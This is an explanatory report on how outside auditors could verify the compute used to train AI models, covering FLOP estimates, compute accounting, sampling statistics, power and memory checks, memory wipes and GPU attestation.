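# How outside auditors can verify the computing power used to train AI, and what hardware security costs in participation

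## What is being verified, and who is checking whom?

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to produce an AI model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication on the kind of number computers use for fractions. Developers run these operations on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic such as Nvidia's GPUs, and a large training run uses thousands of them for months. Some laws and proposed treaties use training compute to decide which models fall under special rules, because more compute has tended to produce more capable models and because chips are physical objects that can't be copied the way code and data can.

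The figures mostly come from the developers themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed the arrangements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none of them included an independent technical way to check a reported total. Compute verification is the attempt to supply one. It involves an operator, who owns or runs the chips, and an auditor, who checks the operator's claims from outside. (Many papers call them the prover and the verifier.)

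### Where the number comes from

A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, the developer feeds it text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The amount of arithmetic this takes depends mostly on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D.

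Start with one token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so this "forward pass" costs about 2N. The "backward pass" then works out how to correct the parameters. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, gives the reason it costs about twice as much: each layer needs one set of corrections for its weights and another for its inputs. That adds 4N, for a total of 6N per token. Over the whole training text:

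training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the estimate in this form, and it remains the usual shortcut.

Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. So:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

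Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25, but this agreement doesn't verify what ran in Meta's data centres. Anyone can count the parameters because Meta published the weights, while the token count comes only from Meta. An outsider who repeats the multiplication has therefore checked only Meta's arithmetic.

The formula is also only an estimate. Among other things, it leaves out part of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the tokens before it. By Kaplan and colleagues' equations, this extra computation, as a share of the 6N, is roughly the length of the text the model handles at once divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers it carries for each token). For a model 16,000 numbers wide, the extra is about 4% when it reads 8,000 tokens at a time and about two thirds at 128,000. This matters for a model like Llama 3.1 405B because Meta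 did the main training at 8,000 tokens, then ran a further stage that eventually raised the length to 128,000. The total worked out above excludes that stage and the later rounds that taught the model to follow instructions.

The way to count N depends on the model. Llama 3.1 405B is "dense", meaning that every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of them, and by convention only those active parameters are counted, as in *UberWeb* (2026). Researchers also disagree about whether to count embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares three such formulas on the same models. Changing the formula moved the estimated rate at which a model's error falls with compute from 0.065 to 0.074. Two honest developers could therefore report different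 totals for identical runs, unless the reporting rule specifies how to count.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) distinguishes model FLOPs, the operations the algorithm requires, from hardware operations, the ones the chip actually executes. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, which increases hardware operations but not model FLOPs. The 6ND formula estimates model FLOPs, while an instrument attached to a chip can only measure hardware operations, so an auditor has to convert one to the other before comparing them.

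### Four claims

Suppose an operator declares that it trained a certain model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on a certain cluster. An auditor may want to test four different claims here:

- the amount claim: how much compute the operator used;
- the hardware claim: which chips did the work;
- the work claim: what the chips computed, meaning this model, from this data, with this code;
- the completeness claim: that the operator did not hide other work.

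One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. An operator could use the declared amount of computing power on a different model, which would make the amount claim true and the work claim false. It could also train the declared model as described and then use the same chips at night for a second one. Everything it said about the first model would be true, but the completeness claim would be false.

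Evidence that supports one claim may not support another. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a power meter cannot by itself confirm that the declared work ran, and find that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much compute could be hidden. Chips with the right security features might do better. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report their location, the amount of compute, the cluster's layout and the data used, but leaves open how well they would resist tampering.

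*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the problem into declared and undeclared uses of compute. It splits the undeclared uses into hidden work on chips the auditor knows about and work on chips the auditor doesn't know about. It also lists the task of deciding whether honestly declared work obeys the rules, which no measurement of compute can settle. As a rule of thumb, a scheme is only as strong as its weakest check, because a cheat needs only one way through and will choose the easiest. If an auditor would catch a false work claim 95% of the time and a hidden cluster 30% of the time, the scheme as a whole would catch a cheat about 30% of the time, and extra effort on checking work claims would barely improve it. Baker and colleagues add that this rule ignores an operator who cheats a little in several places at once.

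### Why "nothing else ran" is the hardest claim

Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* why negative claims are harder to prove than positive ones. A state can prove it has nuclear weapons by detonating one, but it has no comparable way to prove it has none. Similarly, an AI operator can show an inspector what a given team is working on, but it is much harder to show that no other team exists.

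Compute offers a way round part of the problem, because the quantity is finite. If an auditor knows the most that a set of chips could have done, and has confirmed some of what they did, then hidden work has to fit into the remainder:

hidden compute ≤ maximum possible compute − confirmed compute

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) bases a monitoring scheme on this kind of reasoning. The operator shows that a forbidden training run did not happen partly by showing which other runs did. This turns the completeness claim into many work claims, each of which an auditor can examine.

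The remainder can still be large. If a cluster could perform 10^27 FLOP over the period in question and its auditor has confirmed 90% of that, the other 10% is 10^26 FLOP, enough to train Llama 3.1 405B two and a half times. Some of the remainder will be innocent, since chips sit idle, break down and wait for data, so the auditor has to tell idle time from hidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses this problem for a single GPU, where the auditor does not trust the operator's declaration and must check that the chip runs nothing beyond the declared workload.

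The subtraction also covers only the chips on the auditor's list. Harack and colleagues concede that secret chip production would make an accounting of known chips misleading, although the money and skilled people a country commits to known production are not available for secret production. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that an operator could also hide a large run by splitting it across several small, innocent-looking data centres, or by blurring the line between training a model and running it.

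### Three relationships

How much evidence is enough depends on who is asking.

The mildest case is a client checking a cloud service. A small company pays a provider to train or run a model, but cannot see what happens on the provider's machines. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) lists risks to the client, including a backdoor in the model and shortcuts such as training for fewer steps than agreed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) adds a third-party auditor for this case, perhaps a non-profit organisation or a competing provider. If the client suspects foul play, the auditor trains the model again and finds the exact step at which the two runs diverge. The client can then refuse the model or go to court. The client mainly needs to check the work claim, since a client who gets the right model has little reason to care what else the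 provider's chips were doing.

A regulator checking a company cares about the completeness claim, that the company has declared all the large models it trains, because a rule about large models does little if the company can declare one and train another in secret. The regulator also has powers that a client lacks. Shavit notes that governments can require companies to keep records and can impose civil and criminal penalties on those that break the rules.

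The hardest case is a state checking a rival. The operator may be a government with its own hackers and engineers, and perhaps its own chip industry, and no court has authority over both sides. Each side also fears that inspectors will steal its secrets. Ansari argues that hardware in this setting should reveal tampering, with assurance comparable to that of international nuclear inspections, rather than have to provide absolute protection against it. Experts disagree about whether even that is achievable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that estimates for hardware checks useful between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

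Verification methods differ in what the auditor must trust, so they suit different relationships. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares several. Protected areas inside processors are fast, but the auditor must trust the company that made the hardware. Giving the same job to several providers works if at least one of them is honest. Replaying saved stretches of a training run takes little computation and gives statistical evidence. Cryptographic proofs need no trust in the hardware, but they take a lot of computation. A client may be content to trust Nvidia, but a government may not trust chips that a rival designs or could tamper with in the factory.

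### The covert adversary

Much of this literature assumes that the auditor faces a *covert adversary*, a concept that both Shavit and Harack et al. take from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. A covert adversary is willing to break the rules, but only if it is unlikely to be caught. It will not openly turn inspectors away, because refusing would reveal that it isn't complying.

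This assumption makes an auditor's job much easier, and a simple calculation shows why. Let p be the chance of detection, G what the operator gains from cheating undetected, and L what it loses if the auditor finds out. On average, cheating pays only if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L. So the auditor deters it once

p > G / (G + L)

If the penalty for cheating is nine times the gain, a detection chance above 10% is enough to deter it, so an auditor can check just a random sample of the work. The chance must exceed 50% if the penalty equals the gain, and 90% if the penalty is a ninth of the gain.

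A company that faces prosecution is probably near the favourable end of this range, while a state that expects a decisive military advantage and fears nothing worse than sanctions may be near the unfavourable end. The model also does not help against an operator that does not mind being discovered, such as a government that has already decided to leave the treaty.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

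An operator that knows which records the auditor will request can prepare those records specially. The auditor can prevent this by requiring the operator to commit to a fixed version of all its records, without revealing its secrets, before learning which ones the auditor will choose.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same data always gives the same hash. Changing even one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data that share one. An operator can therefore send the auditor a hash today and the data itself next month, and the auditor can hash the data and check that the two hashes match. A hash used this way is called a commitment. If the data is easy to guess, the operator first mixes in a long random number, since otherwise the auditor could hash guesses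 until one matched.

A large training run produces far more data than anyone wants to reveal in one piece. A Merkle tree lets a single hash commit to many items and still allows the operator to open them one at a time. Suppose an operator saves its model at four points in training and calls the saved copies A, B, C and D. Writing H for the hash function, it computes:

- four hashes, one for each copy: a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D);
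- two hashes of pairs: ab = H(a, b) and cd = H(c, d);
- one top hash, the root: H(ab, cd).

The operator sends the auditor only the root. When the auditor later asks to see C, the operator hands over C and two hashes, d and ab. The auditor hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd. If the result equals the root, C is the copy the operator committed to. A, B and D stay private. The saving grows with the tree, because doubling the number of items adds only one hash to the check. For about a million items, the operator hands over twenty hashes along with the requested item.

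In Shavit's scheme, chips would occasionally log hashes of the model weights in their memory, and the operator would later have to produce training records that account for those hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that hashes the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The hashes and the underlying data later go into a secure cluster that the auditor trusts, so the auditor never sees the data directly.

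A commitment shows that the data has not changed since the operator committed to it, but not that the data was true to begin with. An operator can commit to four invented copies of a model as easily as to four real ones, so the auditor needs another way to check whether the data came from real training.

### Two difficulties

Every method of checking compute faces two difficulties. First, the more an auditor relies on security features inside the chip, the fewer chips qualify. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the features his scheme requires, and Baker and colleagues say that insecure chips may need replacing. A strict standard can therefore exclude honest operators with older or different hardware, and even whole countries. Second, honest work does not always give identical numbers. Badash and colleagues explain that the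 same model, given the same input and random seed, can produce different results on different GPUs because the chips round and add in slightly different ways. A single changed bit changes a hash completely, so simply comparing hashes could make an honest operator look dishonest. The auditor must either remove the differences between chips or tolerate some of them, and a dishonest operator can hide its own changes within that tolerance.

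## How can an auditor add up the compute that was used?

The usual method, compute accounting, calculates the difference described in the previous section by subtracting confirmed compute from the maximum possible compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses both amounts in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the auditor checks it. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours left unconfirmed are too few for a violation.

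The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of compute, and how it is divided between training models and running them, among the things outsiders can verify today or in the near future. That is fair for counting chip-hours, but converting them into FLOP is harder.

### From chips to a remainder

The accounting has four steps.

1. Count the chips and the hours they ran. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the power supply of each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect them. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.
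2. Bound the capacity by multiplying the chip-hours by the chip's peak speed. Baker and colleagues would not simply accept the manufacturer's figure, since a manufacturer could be colluding with an operator from its own country. The auditor could compare the chip with a known one, or strip it down and scan its layers.
3. Confirm the declared work, typically by repeating a random sample of it, and count the operations it required.
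4. Subtract the confirmed work from the capacity and compare the result with the smallest run the rules forbid.

Take a cluster of 16,384 H100s, an Nvidia chip that many developers have used for training. Each has a peak of about 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. No real run reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. The share of the peak that goes into the model's own arithmetic is the utilisation. At 40% utilisation, a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes:

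3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (16,384 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40) ≈ 5.9 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 68 days

That comes to about 26.7 million chip-hours. Suppose the auditor has counted them perfectly but doesn't know the utilisation. At 30%, they produce about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50%, about 4.8 × 10^25, a difference of half the size of the declared run. Baker and colleagues give an even wider range for utilisation, from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the quality of the engineering, although training runs commonly reach about 50%.

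The auditor can go wrong with either utilization figure. If it assumes 50%, the declared run accounts for only 21.3 million of the 26.7 million chip-hours, and an honest operator that achieved 40% appears to have a fifth of its chip time missing. If it assumes 40%, an operator that secretly achieves 50% can finish the declared run in 54 days and use the other two weeks for about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP of other computation.

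Baker and colleagues choose the high assumption, which risks casting suspicion on honest operators. To reduce that harm, they would have the auditor use a realistic best case and offer engineering help to operators that fall short of it. They accept that this help amounts to technology transfer, which rival states may not like. Without it, the least expert operators would be the most likely to look guilty.

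### Declared and executed operations

An auditor could instead try to measure the operations themselves. That count would include operations that chips repeat to save memory, which the declared total leaves out.

The repeated work recomputes activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Repeating the whole forward pass once adds 2N operations per token to the usual 6N, an increase of a third. Suppose an operator is so short of memory that it repeats some layers twice, and its extra work averages one and a half forward passes. A model with a declared training compute of 10^25 FLOP then requires 1.5 × 10^25 executed operations.

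Both numbers are correct, but they differ by 5 × 10^24 operations, and a secret training run of that size would produce the same difference. Baker and colleagues propose a cap on the ratio of executed to declared operations. The strictest cap, a ratio of one, would forbid recomputing activations and make training substantially less efficient. It would not make inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, less efficient, because inference has no backward pass and normally repeats no operations.

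The operator can also shrink the remainder by declaring more computation than it performed. It might claim to have run a job more often than it did, submit code containing calculations that its chips never performed, or declare inference whose answers it could predict without running the full model. Baker and colleagues would respond by searching for near-duplicate jobs, inspecting the code, and requiring intermediate results to match as well as final ones. They think calculations that appear in the code but were never performed would be the hardest to catch. Signed operation counts from the chips would help catch all three, if the auditor could trust the chips.

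### How many checks are enough?

Repeating all the declared work would take as much compute as the operator used, so the auditor checks a sample. Suppose a fraction p of the operator's records is false and the auditor picks n of them at random. Each check misses the falsehood with probability 1 − p, and all n checks miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

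P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 checks, an auditor has a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 1% of its records. To have the same chance of catching one that falsifies 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks. A data centre with a billion records needs no more checks than one with a million if the same fraction is false in both, much as a pollster needs about the same sample size for a large country as for a small one.

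The number of inspections needed stays the same as a data centre grows only if cheating takes up the same fraction of its chips. But rules usually concern a run of a certain size, which takes up a smaller fraction of a larger data centre and so requires more inspections to find. For example, a forbidden run on 1,000 chips takes up 1% of a data centre with 100,000 chips, and 300 random inspections will probably find it. In a data centre with a million chips, the same run takes up 0.1%, and the auditor needs 3,000 inspections for the same chance of finding it.

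Deterring cheating can take far fewer checks. If the penalty for cheating is nine times the gain, as in the earlier example, the auditor needs only a better than 10% chance of catching it. Eleven checks are enough if the operator falsifies 1% of its records.

These figures assume that a check always recognises a false record. If it does so only half the time, the auditor needs about twice as many checks. The figures also assume that honest records always pass. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya points out that an auditor cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether a cosmic ray flipped a bit, the auditor's software is wrong, or the operator cheated. If one honest record in a thousand fails, 3,000 checks will produce three false alarms on average. Cankaya therefore wants both sides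 to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, with the operator disclosing more at each stage until they can agree whether the cause was error or malice.

### Shavit's inspections

The hashed weight snapshots in Shavit's 2023 scheme were designed for this kind of sampling. Software in each chip would store the snapshots. Inspectors would then examine a random selection of chips, match any snapshots they found to the operator's training records, and test those records. A big run uses many chips for a long time, so it leaves many snapshots, and the inspectors need to find only one. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could assemble a large untracked stock.

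Later proposals have kept much of this, including the training records, random samples and chip tracking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and an operator can split a training run across small sites.

Later proposals mainly change where the evidence comes from. Shavit relied on software inside the chip. Baker and colleagues treat that as one of six layers and add power meters and devices that record network traffic, some of which could work with chips already in use. Cankaya makes these network recordings the main source of evidence and uses resource accounting only to support them. Cankaya argues that a FLOP total is too coarse for many of the rules states might want. For instance, an auditor could learn little from it about whether an operator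 was using an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

### What a power meter can show

Every operation uses energy, and a meter on the power cable does not depend on any chip or software that the operator controls. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where it keeps them, and the chip's voltage. The operator chooses all of these, so an auditor cannot calculate the number of operations by dividing the total energy by a single fixed figure.

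Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much room this gives a cheat. Suppose that honest declared work could cost anything from r_low to r_high joules per operation. The operator runs its declared work at r_low, while the auditor has to accept an energy bill as large as r_high would produce. The operator can spend the difference on hidden work, together with any energy it saves on overheads such as fans and idle chips:

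hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + saved overhead energy] ÷ r_hidden

Here r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use. The hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free.

With measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, the upper bound on hidden work was 1.16 times the machine's whole capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. An A100 processes 8-bit integers twice as fast as 16-bit floating-point numbers. The bound assumes that every unknown takes the value that most helps the cheater, which may be impossible in practice, but one adversarial schedule still hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. The bound fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions the researchers considered, which included letting the auditor repeat the declared work under known operating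 conditions.

The H100 cluster in the example could execute 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 68 days at its theoretical peak. If the A100 fractions also applied to the H100s, 0.41 of that total would be 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a second Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.059 would be 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Power readings work better for distinguishing training from other work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current sensor on a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million readings per second. The workloads included seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Training was particularly easy to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights.

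These results are for operators that aren't hiding anything. Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, and the method withstood many attempts but not all. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings that the chip produces every second, such as power, memory use and activity. Its classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads. An operator that controls the chip might also be able to falsify the readings.

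Many operators would not let an auditor attach a meter to every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied what an auditor could learn from one meter for a whole facility. When many chips train a model together, they calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second, so the facility's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the researchers used a method from sonar for tracking a drifting signal. On simulated five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

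Varying the amount of work in each training step to an extreme degree was the only one of eight ways to hide training that defeated the tracker. In its strongest form, this method concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but a full day of observation still exposed at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, the method also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same training result.

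The extra compute needed to hide a run makes compute accounting more useful. If 10^25 FLOP are unaccounted for and hiding a run roughly doubles the compute it needs, the operator can hide only a run that would normally take about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It is unknown whether hiding a frontier model's training would take proportionally as much extra compute, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility with many chips. Their tracker also detects a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle would trigger it, and training without that rhythm might escape detection.

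### Filling the memory

To train a model, chips have to hold its weights, activations, gradients and, usually, running averages of past gradients in memory. An auditor can therefore limit hidden work by filling the spare memory with its own data and checking that the data stays there.

The check depends on how fast the operator answers. The auditor supplies random-looking data that the operator cannot compress, then asks for the contents of random locations within a very short time limit. An operator that has deleted the data to make room for something else must fetch it from elsewhere or recalculate it, and will answer late. By the same sampling formula as before, the auditor has to read about 30,000 random locations to be 95% sure of noticing that 0.01% of the data is missing.

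*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested several timed challenges of this sort on real chips. An otherwise idle Nvidia T4 took 19 seconds on average to solve one puzzle that uses both memory and processing power. The average rose to 33 seconds with a small language model running alongside, and to 52 with a larger one. Individual times varied widely, so an auditor would have to average many of them. A second chip of the same type could also answer in place of the first. The paper describes its measurements as indications of use, not proofs.

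This approach works most easily for showing that a chip is idle. *notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note from December 2025, tries to extend it to a chip that is running an approved model. Its method scrambles the approved program cryptographically, which would slow the program down enormously, and the author warns that the note probably contains major errors. The author also suggests a simpler alternative, which is to have technicians from both countries set up the machines together.

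A memory wipe erases any hidden model from the operator's system. The operator overwrites all its storage with the auditor's data, proves that it has done so, and then reloads only approved software and models. The wipe must cover the whole system at once, or the operator could move a hidden model from one part to another to avoid the wipe.

*Memory Wipes*, by the engineering company Amodo Design, reports experiments on a server with H200 chips. Sending enough random data to fill a rack would take two to three hours over an ordinary data-centre link, so the company had the server generate the data from a short seed. Each stored value is a hash that depends on earlier hashes. Recreating a missing value requires a long chain of calculations, which takes more time than the millisecond or so that the auditor allows for a reply.

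From these tests, Amodo Design estimates that wiping one compute tray of a GB200, a newer Nvidia system, would take 43 minutes if the tray had no disks. With 15 terabytes of disk storage, it could take more than 24 hours. The company's test drive, advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second, averaged about 160 while being completely filled. Some memory would not be erased, because the machine needs a minimal operating system to run the wipe, but the company expects to keep that portion below one gigabyte.

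### How small must the remainder be?

An auditor will never account for every operation, so it needs to know how much unexplained compute is tolerable. Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, offers some numbers for an agreement that allows inference on declared chips but restricts training. They came out of about a week's work and are rough estimates, but few other sources give any. At least one of these would have to hold:

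- the auditor can account for more than 95% of the computation, by checking the work done or the memory in use;
- the operator wipes its memory every few minutes;
- the auditor repeats enough of the outputs, accurately enough, that less than 0.01% of the outgoing traffic could carry hidden data.

The background to all three is that ordinary training requires chips to exchange huge quantities of data, while inference only requires them to receive and send text. Restricting the connections between servers should therefore slow training without slowing inference. This approach is weaker against reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by making many attempts at a task and learning from the scores. Most of the compute goes into the attempts, which are themselves inference, so an operator could make the attempts on its declared chips and do the learning on a small number of secret ones.

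The 95% threshold is based on the share of its chips an operator might conceal. Clymer notes that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of 15%, and assumes that a state might conceal around 5% of its chips. If hidden work on declared chips uses less than that share of computing power, it adds little to what the state could already do with its concealed chips.

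The wipes delete the hidden model, so the operator must send it to the servers again. Over a connection limited to 100 kilobytes per second, sending a 3-gigabyte model takes about eight hours. As for the third threshold, current prototypes for checking outputs leave about 1% of the traffic unexplained, because honest reruns differ slightly. That 1% may be enough for an operator that needs to send back only its most useful attempts. Reinforcement learning already starts to work less well when developers keep one attempt in sixteen, so keeping one in ten thousand would probably severely impair it.

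The methods above fall short of these thresholds, some by more than others. Chip-hours alone can't account for 95% of the computation when utilisation could be 30% or 50%. Power readings come close, with 5.9% of capacity unexplained, but only under the tightest restrictions and on one type of chip. A wipe that takes 43 minutes can't be repeated every few minutes. Wiping a diskless tray every eight hours would take it out of service about 9% of the time. That might still stop a 3-gigabyte model, but an operator could get round it by using smaller models.

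Clymer first wrote that it was unclear whether anyone could put such measures in place quickly. In a later edit, Clymer was more optimistic and listed memory checks and repeating outputs as probably workable, but did not include wipes. All three thresholds are based on current training algorithms. Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways around the thresholds, or less if AI systems were doing much of the research.

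## Can a chip report on its own work?

In compute accounting, the auditor measures the hours a chip runs and the electricity it uses, then estimates how much arithmetic it could have done. It would be simpler if the chip could sign a statement of the work it did. Many AI chips can already sign statements about themselves, called attestations, but these identify the software the chip loaded and don't report how many operations it performed.

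Chipmakers built attestation for cloud customers. A hospital that rents a server to process patient records, for example, wants to be sure that the cloud company can't read them. It can use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's owner. The industry calls this confidential computing. Before the hospital sends any records, attestation gives it evidence that the server really has a TEE and is running the right software.

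### One attestation from start to finish

Attestation relies on digital signatures. The signer makes a signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the linked public key. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that a server with an Nvidia GPU is running an agreed training program.

1. **The key.** During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private signing key into the GPU. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software, firmware or host system ever sees it. A certificate from Nvidia vouches for the matching public key.
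2. **The measurement.** When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware that carries Nvidia's signature, and it records hashes of what it loads. These hashes are called measurements. The server's main processor (CPU) does the same for the virtual machine, a walled-off software computer that holds the operating system and the training program.
3. **The challenge.** The auditor sends a fresh random number, or nonce. Without one, the operator could save a good report and send it again whenever an auditor asked.
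4. **The report.** The GPU signs its measurements together with the nonce. The CPU signs a second report about the virtual machine.
5. **The check.** The auditor confirms that the certificate leads back to Nvidia, that Nvidia has not revoked it, that the signature is valid, and that the nonce is the one it sent. It then compares the measurements with published values for approved software. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists a broken certificate chain and a mismatched nonce among the causes of failure.
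6. **The release.** If everything matches, the owner of the model or data sends the key that decrypts it.

The auditor needs both the CPU's report and the GPU's. According to a post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU's measurements cover its firmware and driver. The training program appears only in the CPU's report. Commercial services already combine the two. Intel's, for example, checks the CPU's report, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, and returns a single signed result. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, the customer gets no result.

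Reports that are combined may come from different machines. A valid report with a fresh nonce shows that some genuine GPU answered the challenge, but not that this GPU is in the server doing the work. A dishonest operator could forward the challenge to an honest machine elsewhere and return that machine's answer. In a conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, listed preventing such relay attacks among the open problems in attesting systems with many parts.

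### What the auditor learns

Of the four claims in the first section, attestation best supports the hardware claim, because a genuine chip of a known type must have signed the report. It also partly supports the work claim, since the auditor learns which software the machine started with. But a hash identifies a program without revealing what it does. To find that out, the auditor has to read the source code, build the program and check that the hash matches. If the approved software lets the operator log in and start other programs, the measurements will still match, but the auditor will learn very little about what work the machine did.

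The report does not include the total number of operations. The training program could provide a basis for calculating it by counting the tokens it processes and signing the count when it exports the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, the token count was the number outsiders had to take on trust. A program like this would have let them check that count and calculate the total with the 6ND formula. The count would still cover only that program on the attested machines, so it would not include a second training run on other machines.

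An auditor might prefer to use the chip's own performance counters. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track FLOP, and Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest way to meter computation on the chip. However, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that full confidential mode disables these counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is computing. Nvidia offers a developer mode that leaves the counters on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, according to Nvidia's release notes (2025). An auditor therefore cannot get both a valid attestation and hardware counter readings from these chips.

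A chip's report is also only trustworthy if the TEE withstands attack. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, says that TEEs are designed to resist hostile software, not someone with physical access to the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper likewise puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. That may satisfy a hospital renting from a large cloud company, but it is less reassuring when the suspected cheat owns the building and can get at the chips.

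### From one chip to many

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) described Nvidia's GPU-based TEE as the only accelerator TEE then entering large-scale use. On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, it also needs a host CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which isolate and attest a whole virtual machine. Some network equipment can attest too. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several of its network cards and the switch that connects its newest GPUs.

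A TEE around a single GPU is of little use for checking a large training run, so the important question is how many GPUs one protected environment can hold. Nvidia has extended the protection with each generation, either to more GPUs or to the links between them:

| Nvidia system | GPUs in one protected environment | Links between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (such as the H100), basic mode | 1 | none |
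| Hopper, multi-GPU mode | 8 | unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | up to 8 | encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, a full rack | encrypted |

As recently as August 2025, Nvidia allowed only one B200 per protected virtual machine, according to its release notes. In April 2026, Ansari called the lack of multi-GPU support the central limitation of accelerator TEEs. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* now lists protection for the whole Vera Rubin rack, which Nvidia says is in full production. A trade report, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, names eleven cloud providers adopting the company's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud.

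Even so, the 16,384-chip cluster from the previous section would need 2,048 eight-GPU servers or 228 of the new racks. Each server or rack would produce its own evidence, and the auditor would have to establish that they formed one cluster with nothing unattested connected to it. In their talk, Nertney and Gilson covered an Nvidia scheme for confidential computing across several machines, but they also called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single system.

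### How much does protection slow training?

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs run with confidential mode on and off on a server with eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but they describe each configuration in detail.

With protection on, training took 13% longer for a conventional model with 41 billion parameters in a 16-bit number format, and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters. The conventional model's slowdown rose to 24% in an 8-bit format. The arithmetic ran at almost full speed, and the delay came from encrypting the data that the GPUs exchange. The 8-bit format speeds up the arithmetic but not the exchange, so encryption took up a larger share of the time.

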